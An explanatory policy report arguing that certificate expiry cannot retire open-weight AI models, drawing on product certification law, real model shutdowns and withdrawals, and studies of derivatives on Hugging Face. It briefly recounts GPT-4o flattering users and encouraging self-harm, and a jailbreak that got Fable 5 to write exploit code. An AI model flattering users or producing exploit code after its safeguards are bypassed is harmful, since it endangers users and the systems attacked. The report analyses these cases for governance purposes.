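# Why certificate expiry cannot retire open-weight AI models

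## What a certificate's expiry does, and what publishing weights changes

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A certificate of conformity is a document in which an independent organisation states that a product meets legal requirements. Many of these certificates expire, which is useful for ordinary goods because a manufacturer without a valid certificate may have to stop selling.

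Governments are debating whether someone should check powerful AI models before release, and a certificate that expires is an obvious idea to borrow from other products. It is harder to apply to open-weight models than to ordinary goods because, after publication, the developer holds only one of many copies, and nobody needs the developer's help to run the others.

### What a certificate is and why it has an end date

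Before a manufacturer sells a new bicycle helmet design in the European Union, the design has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets legal requirements. Part of this assessment is done by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to test products and issue certificates. Annex V of the EU regulation on protective equipment (EUR-Lex, 2026) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer sends in its technical documentation and a specimen. The notified body studies both, runs tests, and issues a certificate if the design passes. The certificate lasts at most five years and covers the design, so one certificate can apply to a hundred thousand helmets.

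The limit exists because a finding that was true can stop being true. The manufacturer may switch to a cheaper foam, in which case it has to report the change and get it approved. Researchers may learn something about head injuries that makes the old test look too easy, and the notified body has to keep up with such developments. Standards bodies also revise their standards, but a revision does not automatically cancel existing certificates, according to the European Commission's *Validity of an EC type-examination certificate and revision of harmonised standards*. The manufacturer has to work out whether the revision matters for the safety of its product, and if it does, the design needs a further assessment.

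All of these duties depend on somebody noticing a change, but the end date applies regardless. The manufacturer must ask for a review at least six months before it, even if nothing has changed. If the design, the standards and the state of knowledge are unchanged, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. Expiry is therefore a deadline for fresh evidence, and a helmet is no weaker the day after its certificate lapses than the day before. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, also uses expiring certificates for certain high-risk AI systems, with limits of four or five years, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 44*.

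### Legal force, supply and use

A certificate loses its legal force when it expires, but expiry alone does not stop anyone from supplying or using the model.

When a certificate expires, supply stops if the law requires a certificate for supply and the supplier obeys. The helmet rules have this requirement. When the EU replaced its older directive on protective equipment, the European Commission's *Guidance document on the implementation of Article 47 on transitional provisions* explained that certificates under the old law would expire by 21 April 2023 at the latest, and that a manufacturer would then need a new one. Likewise, if a notified body concludes after a review that a certificate is no longer valid, it withdraws the certificate, and the manufacturer must "cease the placing on the market". Placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the Union, such as the delivery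 of a new batch of helmets from the factory to a wholesaler. A helmet that a cyclist already owns has already been placed on the market.

The European Commission's *PPE Regulation (EU) 2016/425 Guidelines* (2023) reproduce the articles that divide responsibility for certificates and products. Notified bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate. Market surveillance authorities, the national offices that police goods on sale, can order the withdrawal or recall of products further down the supply chain. To do so, they must have reason to suspect a risk and must find that the product breaks the rules, and a certificate's expiry is not such a finding.

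Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, as when a shop takes unsold helmets off the shelf. Recall applies to products people already have, as when the manufacturer asks owners to send their helmets back. The AI Act applies both terms to AI systems and counts disabling a system as a form of recall, in definitions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*. Both definitions describe a measure "aiming" at a result, which leaves open whether the result is achievable.

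Security software is a closer comparison than helmets. The US standards agency, NIST, runs a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, for use by the US and Canadian governments. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, every certificate issued under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, lost its active status and moved to a "historical list" on 22 September 2026. The modules still encrypt data, and the programme still supports buying and using them for existing systems.

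### Hosted models and published weights

Users send requests to a hosted model over the internet, and the model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. The weights never leave those servers. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them wherever they like. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish this from traditional open source, which would also require the training data and the code. Control depends on the weights, since anyone who has them can also change them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

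A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. People usually make one by fine-tuning, which means training the original model further on new data. They can also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model's weights so that it fits on a smaller machine.

Developers also use the term "deprecation", which has no fixed legal meaning, for announcing that they will stop supporting or serving a model. After deprecating a hosted model, the developer normally turns the service off. With an open-weight model, the developer can stop updates and support, and perhaps remove the official download.

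*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which at the time of writing had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that stores models. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same flaw, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but it could not have removed the faulty one from machines that already had it.

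Casper and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access to models as a spectrum with one critical boundary, the point at which the weights become public. Before that point, a developer can update safety filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to the copies. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot later turn the published model back into a hosted one.

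### Whether any government certifies these models

As of December 2026, no government is known to issue certificates of conformity for open-weight models near the limit of what AI can do.

The European Union's AI Act uses the vocabulary of certification but does not certify model weights. It defines conformity assessment as a check on high-risk AI systems, and it treats general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models, separately. A company that builds an open-weight model into a high-risk product may need a certificate for that product. A 2026 amendment has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

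On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the US government early access to some frontier models. The access is voluntary, and the order bars reading it as a licensing or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Critics at the Center for American Progress still call the resulting review the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime", but it seems not to cover open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that those made by US companies are exempt. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

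China is the hardest case to classify. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, though Özcan and colleagues found that they mostly cover content control, intellectual property and user rights. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to its existing compliance rules to control the release of a very capable model. That would still be a check before release, not a certificate that expires some years later.

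The helmet and the encryption module are therefore analogies, but developers have already lost control over published copies of real models.

### When expiry would retire a model

Suppose that a government did certify AI models and gave each certificate an end date. Expiry would take a model out of use only if three conditions held:

1. Someone needs the certificate in order to supply or use the model.
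2. That person or company can stop the supply or the use.
3. Copies can be recognised as the certified model.

New helmets meet all three conditions. The manufacturer needs the certificate to keep selling them, it controls the factory, and an inspector can identify the design by the type number listed on the certificate. How well an AI model meets the conditions depends heavily on where its weights are.

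| Where the model is | Who needs the certificate? | Can they stop supply or use? | Is the model recognisable? | What expiry could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer | Yes, both | Yes | Supply and use |
| On the developer's download page | The developer | Only new downloads from that page | Yes | One source of supply |
| On a stranger's machine | Perhaps a business; hardly a private user | The holder can, the developer cannot | Yes, if anyone sees the file | Use, if the holder chooses to comply |
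| On a stranger's machine, after fine-tuning | Unclear | The holder can, the developer cannot | Often not | Perhaps nothing |

If the law required a certificate to offer a hosted model, expiry would be easy to enforce, because every request passes through servers that the developer or its partners can turn off. Governments can already exert this kind of control without a certificate. Hogue-Spears recounts that in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model.

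If the developer hosts the weights on its own page, expiry could oblige it to take the file down. That would make the model somewhat harder to find, but everyone who had already downloaded the file would still have it and could upload it somewhere else.

Certificate expiry cannot retire a copy that a stranger has downloaded, mainly because nobody else controls that copy. A law could forbid using the model without a valid certificate, and a bank or a hospital would probably comply because auditors and customers ask questions, but someone running the model at home doesn't face that scrutiny. An inspector could recognize an unaltered copy because it is identical to the original, but would first have to see the file.

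Under the helmet rules, a design change that may affect safety needs fresh approval. By the same logic, a fine-tuned model was never certified, so it is unaffected when the original model's certificate ends. There is good reason to apply this logic to AI, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and test results for the original are then little guide to the derivative. The best defences known to Casper and colleagues held for only several hundred steps of hostile training when other researchers attacked them.

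If the law instead extended the certificate to every derivative, someone would have to recognise those derivatives. Developers can hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Statistical tests can establish with little computation whether two models share an origin, but tracing descent across a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. Existing methods also handle merged models badly, and they can fail when someone deliberately hides where a model came from.

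The best reply to this argument is that parties other than the developer can also stop supply. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on published weights could be enforced, despite the common claim that bad actors would simply download them. They would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of those companies. He adds that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also holds that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

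MacCarthy is right that hosts matter, and for most commercial users a model that no reputable host will carry is close to retired. But his proposal relies on a prohibition addressed to hosts. The expiry of a developer's certificate would not bind them unless a law made it binding, and they would still have to recognise the model's derivatives. MacCarthy also concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and looks to cooperation with China to close that gap. A ban on hosts also would not stop a person who saved the file in the week it came out and owns a machine that can run it. The only effective check on that person comes before publication, which is when OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make gpt-oss.

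## Switching off a hosted model and withdrawing published weights

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of its two newest models within hours of receiving a letter from the US government. It could do this because it controlled every copy that its users could reach. Two years earlier, Microsoft had deleted a language model within hours of publishing it, but people had already downloaded the weights, and anyone can still get them.

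### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look harmful. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

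Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US citizens could still lawfully use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

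The government used an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain future exports, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department cited two legal provisions, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on exports that could serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

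These provisions probably do not cover the use of a hosted model. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but "release" has usually meant handing over the technology itself, and the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The treatment of ordinary software counts against this reply, because the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

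Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Whether this could justify cutting off every foreign user depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic called it a minor finding. In its later tests, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

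Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the shutdown mostly hurt defenders, because finding and fixing flaws is their daily work.

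Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the same capability. If they did, the government had switched off one source of the capability but left others that it could not switch off by sending a letter to a developer.

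On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

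This was an export order. Anthropic held no certificate for either model, so none could expire. Unlike a certificate, which expires on a date known in advance, the order came without warning and, according to HEAL Security, would have stayed in force until the department replaced or rescinded it.

The episode is still good evidence about expiry, because enforcing an expired certificate would also depend on the developer's control over its servers. If US law had required a certificate for Fable 5 and it had expired on 12 June, Anthropic would have had to stop serving the model, and could have done so in the same few hours. This method works but is imprecise, since Anthropic also cut off users whom the order did not cover.

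Hosting also made the repair possible. The new classifier is a separate system that checks requests on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could install it once and then turn Fable 5 back on for everyone. Someone running a private copy of the weights could leave the classifier out.

### How hosted models normally end

Developers routinely switch off hosted models without being ordered to. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes deprecated models, which still work but have a retirement date, from retired models, for which all requests fail. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were due to retire on 15 June 2026, three days after the export order arrived. The automation company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using them would stop working.

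A retirement date is probably the closest thing AI has to an effective expiry date. Users know it in advance, and it applies even if nothing is wrong with the model. Retirement removes access without requiring any change to the weights, so the developer can restore access later. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and it has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

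### WizardLM-2 and the missing safety test

The case of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 is close to what would happen if an open-weight model lost a certificate. Microsoft released the model without completing its internal approval process, then immediately tried to withdraw it.

Microsoft required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In mid-April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 without the required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. Microsoft deleted the model a few hours later. The team apologised on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, saying it had forgotten the test because it was unfamiliar with the new release process, and promised to republish the model as soon as testing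 was finished. No official re-release is known.

Several people had downloaded the weights in those few hours and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The best-known copy is *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, on the Hugging Face account of the user alpindale. Its commit history goes back to 16 April, the day after the release date in the model's description. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the licensor cannot revoke at will, so the licence still allowed anyone to copy, change and redistribute the files after the deletion.

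More than two years later, alpindale's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, still offered the weights and showed almost 10,000 downloads in the previous month. People without a powerful computer could also pay to use the model. In 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many suppliers, still advertised it on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* for 62 cents per million tokens (fragments of text).

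OctoAI, which hosted models for businesses, had put WizardLM-2 online shortly before Microsoft deleted it. OctoAI kept the model up and had a testing firm, Vijil, try 9,900 prompts on it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model from which Microsoft's team had made it. This is weak evidence that WizardLM-2 would have passed the test Microsoft required, because OctoAI was selling access to the model and Vijil's test was not necessarily the same one. If it would have passed, the model was sound but uncertified, and the copies did little harm. If it had failed badly, the copies would have spread the same way, and OctoAI would have had to decide for itself whether to stop hosting it.

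The first of the three conditions under which expiry could retire a model is that someone needs the certificate. WizardLM-2 met this condition only within Microsoft. The research team needed the board's approval to publish the model, but alpindale, OctoAI and OpenRouter did not need it to share or serve the model.

Microsoft met the second condition, control over supply or use, only for its own pages, which it took down about as quickly as any company could. It could not delete files from other people's accounts or computers. Nothing public suggests that it asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, and it declined to comment to 404 Media.

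The third condition, that copies be recognisable, was the easiest to meet. Alpindale kept the model's name and description, and OpenRouter still lists the model under Microsoft's name, so anyone could find the copies by searching. Better watermarks would not have helped, because the copies were already easy to identify and nobody had a duty to remove them.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it but could not get the weights back. A developer is unlikely to succeed when a certificate expires years after release. With a five-year certificate, people would have five years to download the weights, and by then many businesses might depend on the model.

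Hosts could have done more than Microsoft to withdraw WizardLM-2. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, recount that the site's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without its browser demo. Staff later blocked access completely. Hugging Face can evidently remove a model when it wants to, but Hugging Face was not obliged to remove WizardLM-2 by Microsoft's missed test.

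### Withdrawals after new evidence

Developers have also withdrawn open-weight models after problems came to light, or at least soon afterwards.

Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Its developers trained it on data from LAION, a huge index of online images and captions. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that the index contained links to sexual abuse images of children. LAION took the index offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the original. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for withdrawing models that could still produce such images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

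Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, describing this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Two AI safety experts had recently been asking companies why the model was still available. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), they suggested that their questions had prompted the removal. The timing fits, but Runway did not confirm it. Hugging Face told the experts that it had not taken the model down itself.

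The model stayed in circulation. Another hosting site, Civitai, kept offering it and hundreds of derivatives, and told the two experts that it would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, somebody had set up an unofficial replacement by 7 September, nine days after the removal. That page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed more than two million downloads in late 2025. Runway had little basis for objecting to a mirror because the licence it had used, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (listed on Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page), prohibits a list of harmful uses but allows redistribution.

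Something similar happened to Microsoft again with VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long recordings of realistic speech. Microsoft published the model on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, it announced in its *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It also deleted the weights of the largest version. A developer had saved the code about two days earlier and posted a backup on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing software, with a note saying they had backed up the models too. Other users preserved the largest version under its original MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, and a copy under Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* was still online in August 2026.

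VibeVoice is in some ways a better test of withdrawal than WizardLM-2, because Microsoft had a stronger reason to withdraw it. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 in 2024 because it had forgotten a procedure, and VibeVoice in 2025 because it had evidence of misuse. Copies of both models remained available.

### Gemma, which was both hosted and published

Google's Gemma 3 is an example of both kinds of withdrawal. Google had published the weights under its own terms of use and also let people try the model in AI Studio, a website for developers. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and links to news articles about them.

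Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. It said that it had built the model for developers and researchers, but that other people had been using the site to ask factual questions. The removal stopped people from asking Gemma questions on AI Studio, such as those about a senator, but developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, as VentureBeat noted in *Developers beware*.

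In a letter of 21 November, reproduced in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications, and that Google did not control the platforms where they shared them. She was right to conclude that the model "has not been contained", but she also told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, which it hosts, but closing its own Gemma services and download pages would not have stopped the applications she described from working.

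After the same events, VentureBeat advised businesses to save their work before a company removes the model behind it, since anyone without a local copy can lose access at any time. That is sensible advice, but it also means that each publicised withdrawal gives people a reason to keep their own copies of the next model, which makes later withdrawals less effective.

### What a withdrawal still changes

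Withdrawing an open-weight model can still reduce its use. The developer removes the official download and stops publishing updates, answering questions and vouching for the model. A hospital that needs a supplier's help when something breaks then has good reason to switch to another model. Beginners may give up when a link fails, and software that automatically downloads the weights from the original address stops working until somebody changes the address.

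These effects are real but often small. After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5, one of the world's most popular image generators, a user called aki0327 asked for help in a forum thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. The official page no longer loaded, and there was no way to accept the licence. Another user replied with the address of the mirror, which was enough to fix the problem.

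Suddenly withdrawing a model can also draw attention to it. OctoAI observed a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted it, because Reddit users assumed that a model that hadn't been tested for toxicity must be unusually toxic. Many of them might never have heard of the model if Microsoft had left the files up and finished the test.

Ending updates has mixed effects on safety. It makes a model less attractive over time, which helps if the aim is to get people to move on, but those who keep using it no longer receive corrections or warnings from its maker. The people a safety withdrawal is most meant to stop, such as those producing abuse images, have little use for official support, because the file they downloaded works as well as it ever did.

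Age probably does more than withdrawal to reduce the use of open-weight models. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the page for an archive copy on Hugging Face, describes the model as several major generations out of date. Most users eventually want a better model, and they would have switched even if Runway had left its page up. A regulator could not rely on this for a dangerous model, because an attacker may be content with an old model that works, and its better replacement may be even more dangerous.

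Withdrawing published weights has the most effect on people who depend on the official source, and the least on people who already have the weights or know where else to find them. The size of the second group depends largely on how many copies and derivatives others make before the official page disappears.

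## What happens to copies and derivatives on Hugging Face

*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the site held more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, an open-weight model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If a government had certified a Qwen model and the certificate expired, somebody would have to work out which derivatives were affected. The obvious place to look is the model card, where an uploader describes a model and can name its parent and licence. There are no certificates to trace this way yet, but researchers have traced licences across the whole site.

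### How the researchers traced licences

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied ethical-use restrictions, the licence clauses that forbid uses such as surveillance, malware or election interference. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025. Developers who write these clauses usually want them to cover later versions too. But fine-tuning a model does not copy its licence into the new weights, so the restriction stays visible only if each new uploader restates it.

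The team first traced which models were derived from which. They read the field in which uploaders can name a base model, then the text of the model card and the name of the repository, which often shows that a model is a compressed copy. This produced 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. On a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links agreed with those that GPT-5 found. But GPT-5 read the same pages, so this check could not detect a parent that the uploader never mentioned.

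A program then scored the text of each licence, adding points for harmful uses named close to words such as "must not" and for references to an acceptable-use policy. If a repository gave only the name of a well-known licence, the program used the standard text. The team tested the program on 200 common licences that GPT-5 and a human had labelled separately. The two agreed on 191, and the team settled the other nine by discussion. The program caught 81 of the 89 restrictive licences and wrongly flagged three of the other 111, for a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.96.

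The main audit started from 1,916 restricted models with no known parent and followed 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. Each derivation is one step, so a compressed version of a fine-tuned model is two steps from the original.

### How quickly restrictions drop out of sight

The share of descendants that still show a restriction halves about every 1.31 steps. After h steps it is roughly:

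retention(h) ≈ 0.5^(h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The curve fits the overall data closely (R² = 0.98), though the rate varies between families such as Llama and Mistral.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many descendants an outsider could still audit, meaning that public evidence could settle whether a restriction applied. They counted a model as auditable only if they could classify its licence and those of all its ancestors. For a merger of restricted and unrestricted models, the model's page also had to contain enough information to resolve the conflict.

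After one step, 38% of descendants were auditable. The share was above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The team defines the "governance horizon" as the first step at which at most 20% of descendants are auditable, here the seventh.

The 38% and the 59% from the fitted curve are compatible because they measure different things. The curve measures whether a restriction is visible, and its data include a model once for each restricted source it descends from, whereas the audit counts each model only once. A model can also be auditable after losing its restriction, for example if its uploader chose a permissive licence that plainly contradicts the parent's terms.

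A horizon of seven steps is less reassuring than it sounds, because most descendants are within the first few steps and a threshold of 40% instead of 20% would shorten the horizon to one step. The 38% is probably somewhat too low, however, because the team treated every licence that was neither restrictive nor recognisably permissive as unknown. A clearly stated licence that only bars commercial use would therefore count as missing.

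Licence restrictions seem to be lost mostly because people leave out information rather than deliberately override the terms. When people merged a restricted model with an unrestricted one, they put a permissive licence on the result in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. Missing information was far more common, especially in later generations.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. More downloads did not predict more thorough documentation. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences do not mention it, so anyone relying on those pages would miss the policy even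 for the original models.

Model cards also rarely disclose distillation in a standard way. A distilled model is not strictly a derivative, but it may have inherited the flaw that led the model it was distilled from to lose its certificate. Model cards are therefore a reasonable way to find a model's parent if the uploader was careful and honest, but they can't be relied on to find everything descended from a model that has lost its certificate.

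### Why software packages keep better records

Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement for Python software on PyPI, to see whether licence terms get lost like this in all open ecosystems. They scored licences from 0 for the most permissive to 1 for the GPL family, which requires people who distribute software built on GPL code to pass on the same terms. The average score fell from 1 for the starting packages to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The first drop was about as steep as the one among AI models, but the decline mostly stopped after that.

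This is probably because a Python package may not work unless its developer lists the packages it needs in a file that the installer reads, whereas a fine-tuned model runs even if its developer doesn't record the parent model.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The researchers left out packages with no identifiable licence, although missing licences were the main problem among AI models. They also measured how strict the licences were, not whether anyone could audit them.

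### Inheritance rules and compulsory declarations

The team then simulated rules a platform could apply to models with no stated licence. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes on the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Mandatory declaration works the same way, except that the model counts as restricted if no ancestor has a usable licence. The researchers applied each rule to a random share of these models and repeated the draw 500 times.

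| Share of missing licences the platform acts on | Average horizon with inheritance | Average horizon with mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

A family in which nobody ever stated a licence has none to inherit, so it stays undecidable unless the platform fills the gap, as it does under mandatory declaration. At 75%, results varied a lot around the averages. With mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from eight steps to more than 30, depending on which models the platform happened to fix.

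Part of this advantage is true by definition, because the default settles a model's status without anyone finding out what its maker intended. A default would be easier to justify for certificates, because a buyer such as a hospital could treat any model that doesn't show a valid certificate as uncertified, without tracing the model's ancestors. But this rule would put a harmless model with a neglected page in the same category as a derivative of a model found to be dangerous, and it would affect only people who look for a certificate.

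Xu and colleagues conclude that the record should accompany the model, through signatures in the weights or a register of derivations that the platform keeps, but they describe such tools as immature.

### A certificate number on a base model's page

Suppose a regulator certifies an open-weight model, and the developer puts the certificate number and "valid until 31 December 2030" on the model's page. People then make 1,000 derivatives of the model, 300 derivatives of those, and 100 derivatives of those 300.

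If certificate numbers survived as often as licence restrictions do, then based on the fitted curve, about 589 pages in the first generation would still show the number, as would 104 in the second and 20 in the third. The total is 713 of 1,400 derivatives, or about half. A model five steps from the original would have a 7% chance of still showing it. These figures are an analogy, not a forecast, because the family sizes are invented and the survival rate comes from licences.

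The real figure could be lower, because licences have a dedicated field on Hugging Face and some require people to pass their terms on, while a certificate number might have neither advantage. The figure could also be higher, because a certificate is good advertising. A higher figure would not necessarily be better, since a copied number could suggest that the regulator had tested the fine-tuned versions when it had not.

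The expiry date could also become wrong. If the regulator withdrew the certificate early, in 2028, the 713 pages would still show it as valid until 2030 unless each uploader corrected the date. If the regulator renewed it, the same pages would wrongly suggest that it had lapsed. A link to an official register would solve this for the pages that kept the link. The other 687 pages would not mention a certificate at all.

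### Whether old models retire themselves

All this matters less if people soon stop using old models anyway. There is decent evidence that most users do, and that they now stop sooner than before.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers, counting only papers that used a model as part of their method. Use typically rose to a peak and then declined. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about 18 months. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter for each later year of release. Open weights made little difference to how long a model stayed in use.

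Commercial use can fall even faster. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses OpenRouter data on the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's Llama models accounted for 37.4% of the text processed in January 2025, but by August none of them was in the top ten. Hugging Face reports that active interest in a new model on its platform lasts about six weeks on average.

If these patterns hold, most models would get most of their use before a five-year certificate expired. This counts in favour of retirement by disuse, but also against expiry, because most users would already have left.

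Disuse is a much less dependable way to end all use. Trišović counts a model's lifespan as over when its use falls to half its peak, which can still be a lot of use for a popular model. People also kept building new models from Llama's weights after it dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten, when it still accounted for about a tenth of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted on Hugging Face. Measuring only paid use would have missed this activity.

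Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. They fitted each model's growth to a curve borrowed from research on how scientific papers gather citations. Some models faded quickly, while others that had peaked at a similar time kept attracting new versions for much longer.

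Predicting which models will last is hard. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put its total at 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year after its release. A regulator trying to base an expiry date on how long a model will stay in use would face the same difficulty.

### What download counts miss

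*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the longest record of downloads, based on Hugging Face's weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025. Models released before 2023, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's CLIP, make up a disproportionate share of the raw counts. Much of this downloading is automated. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads a small, old Meta model whenever its developers run their tests.

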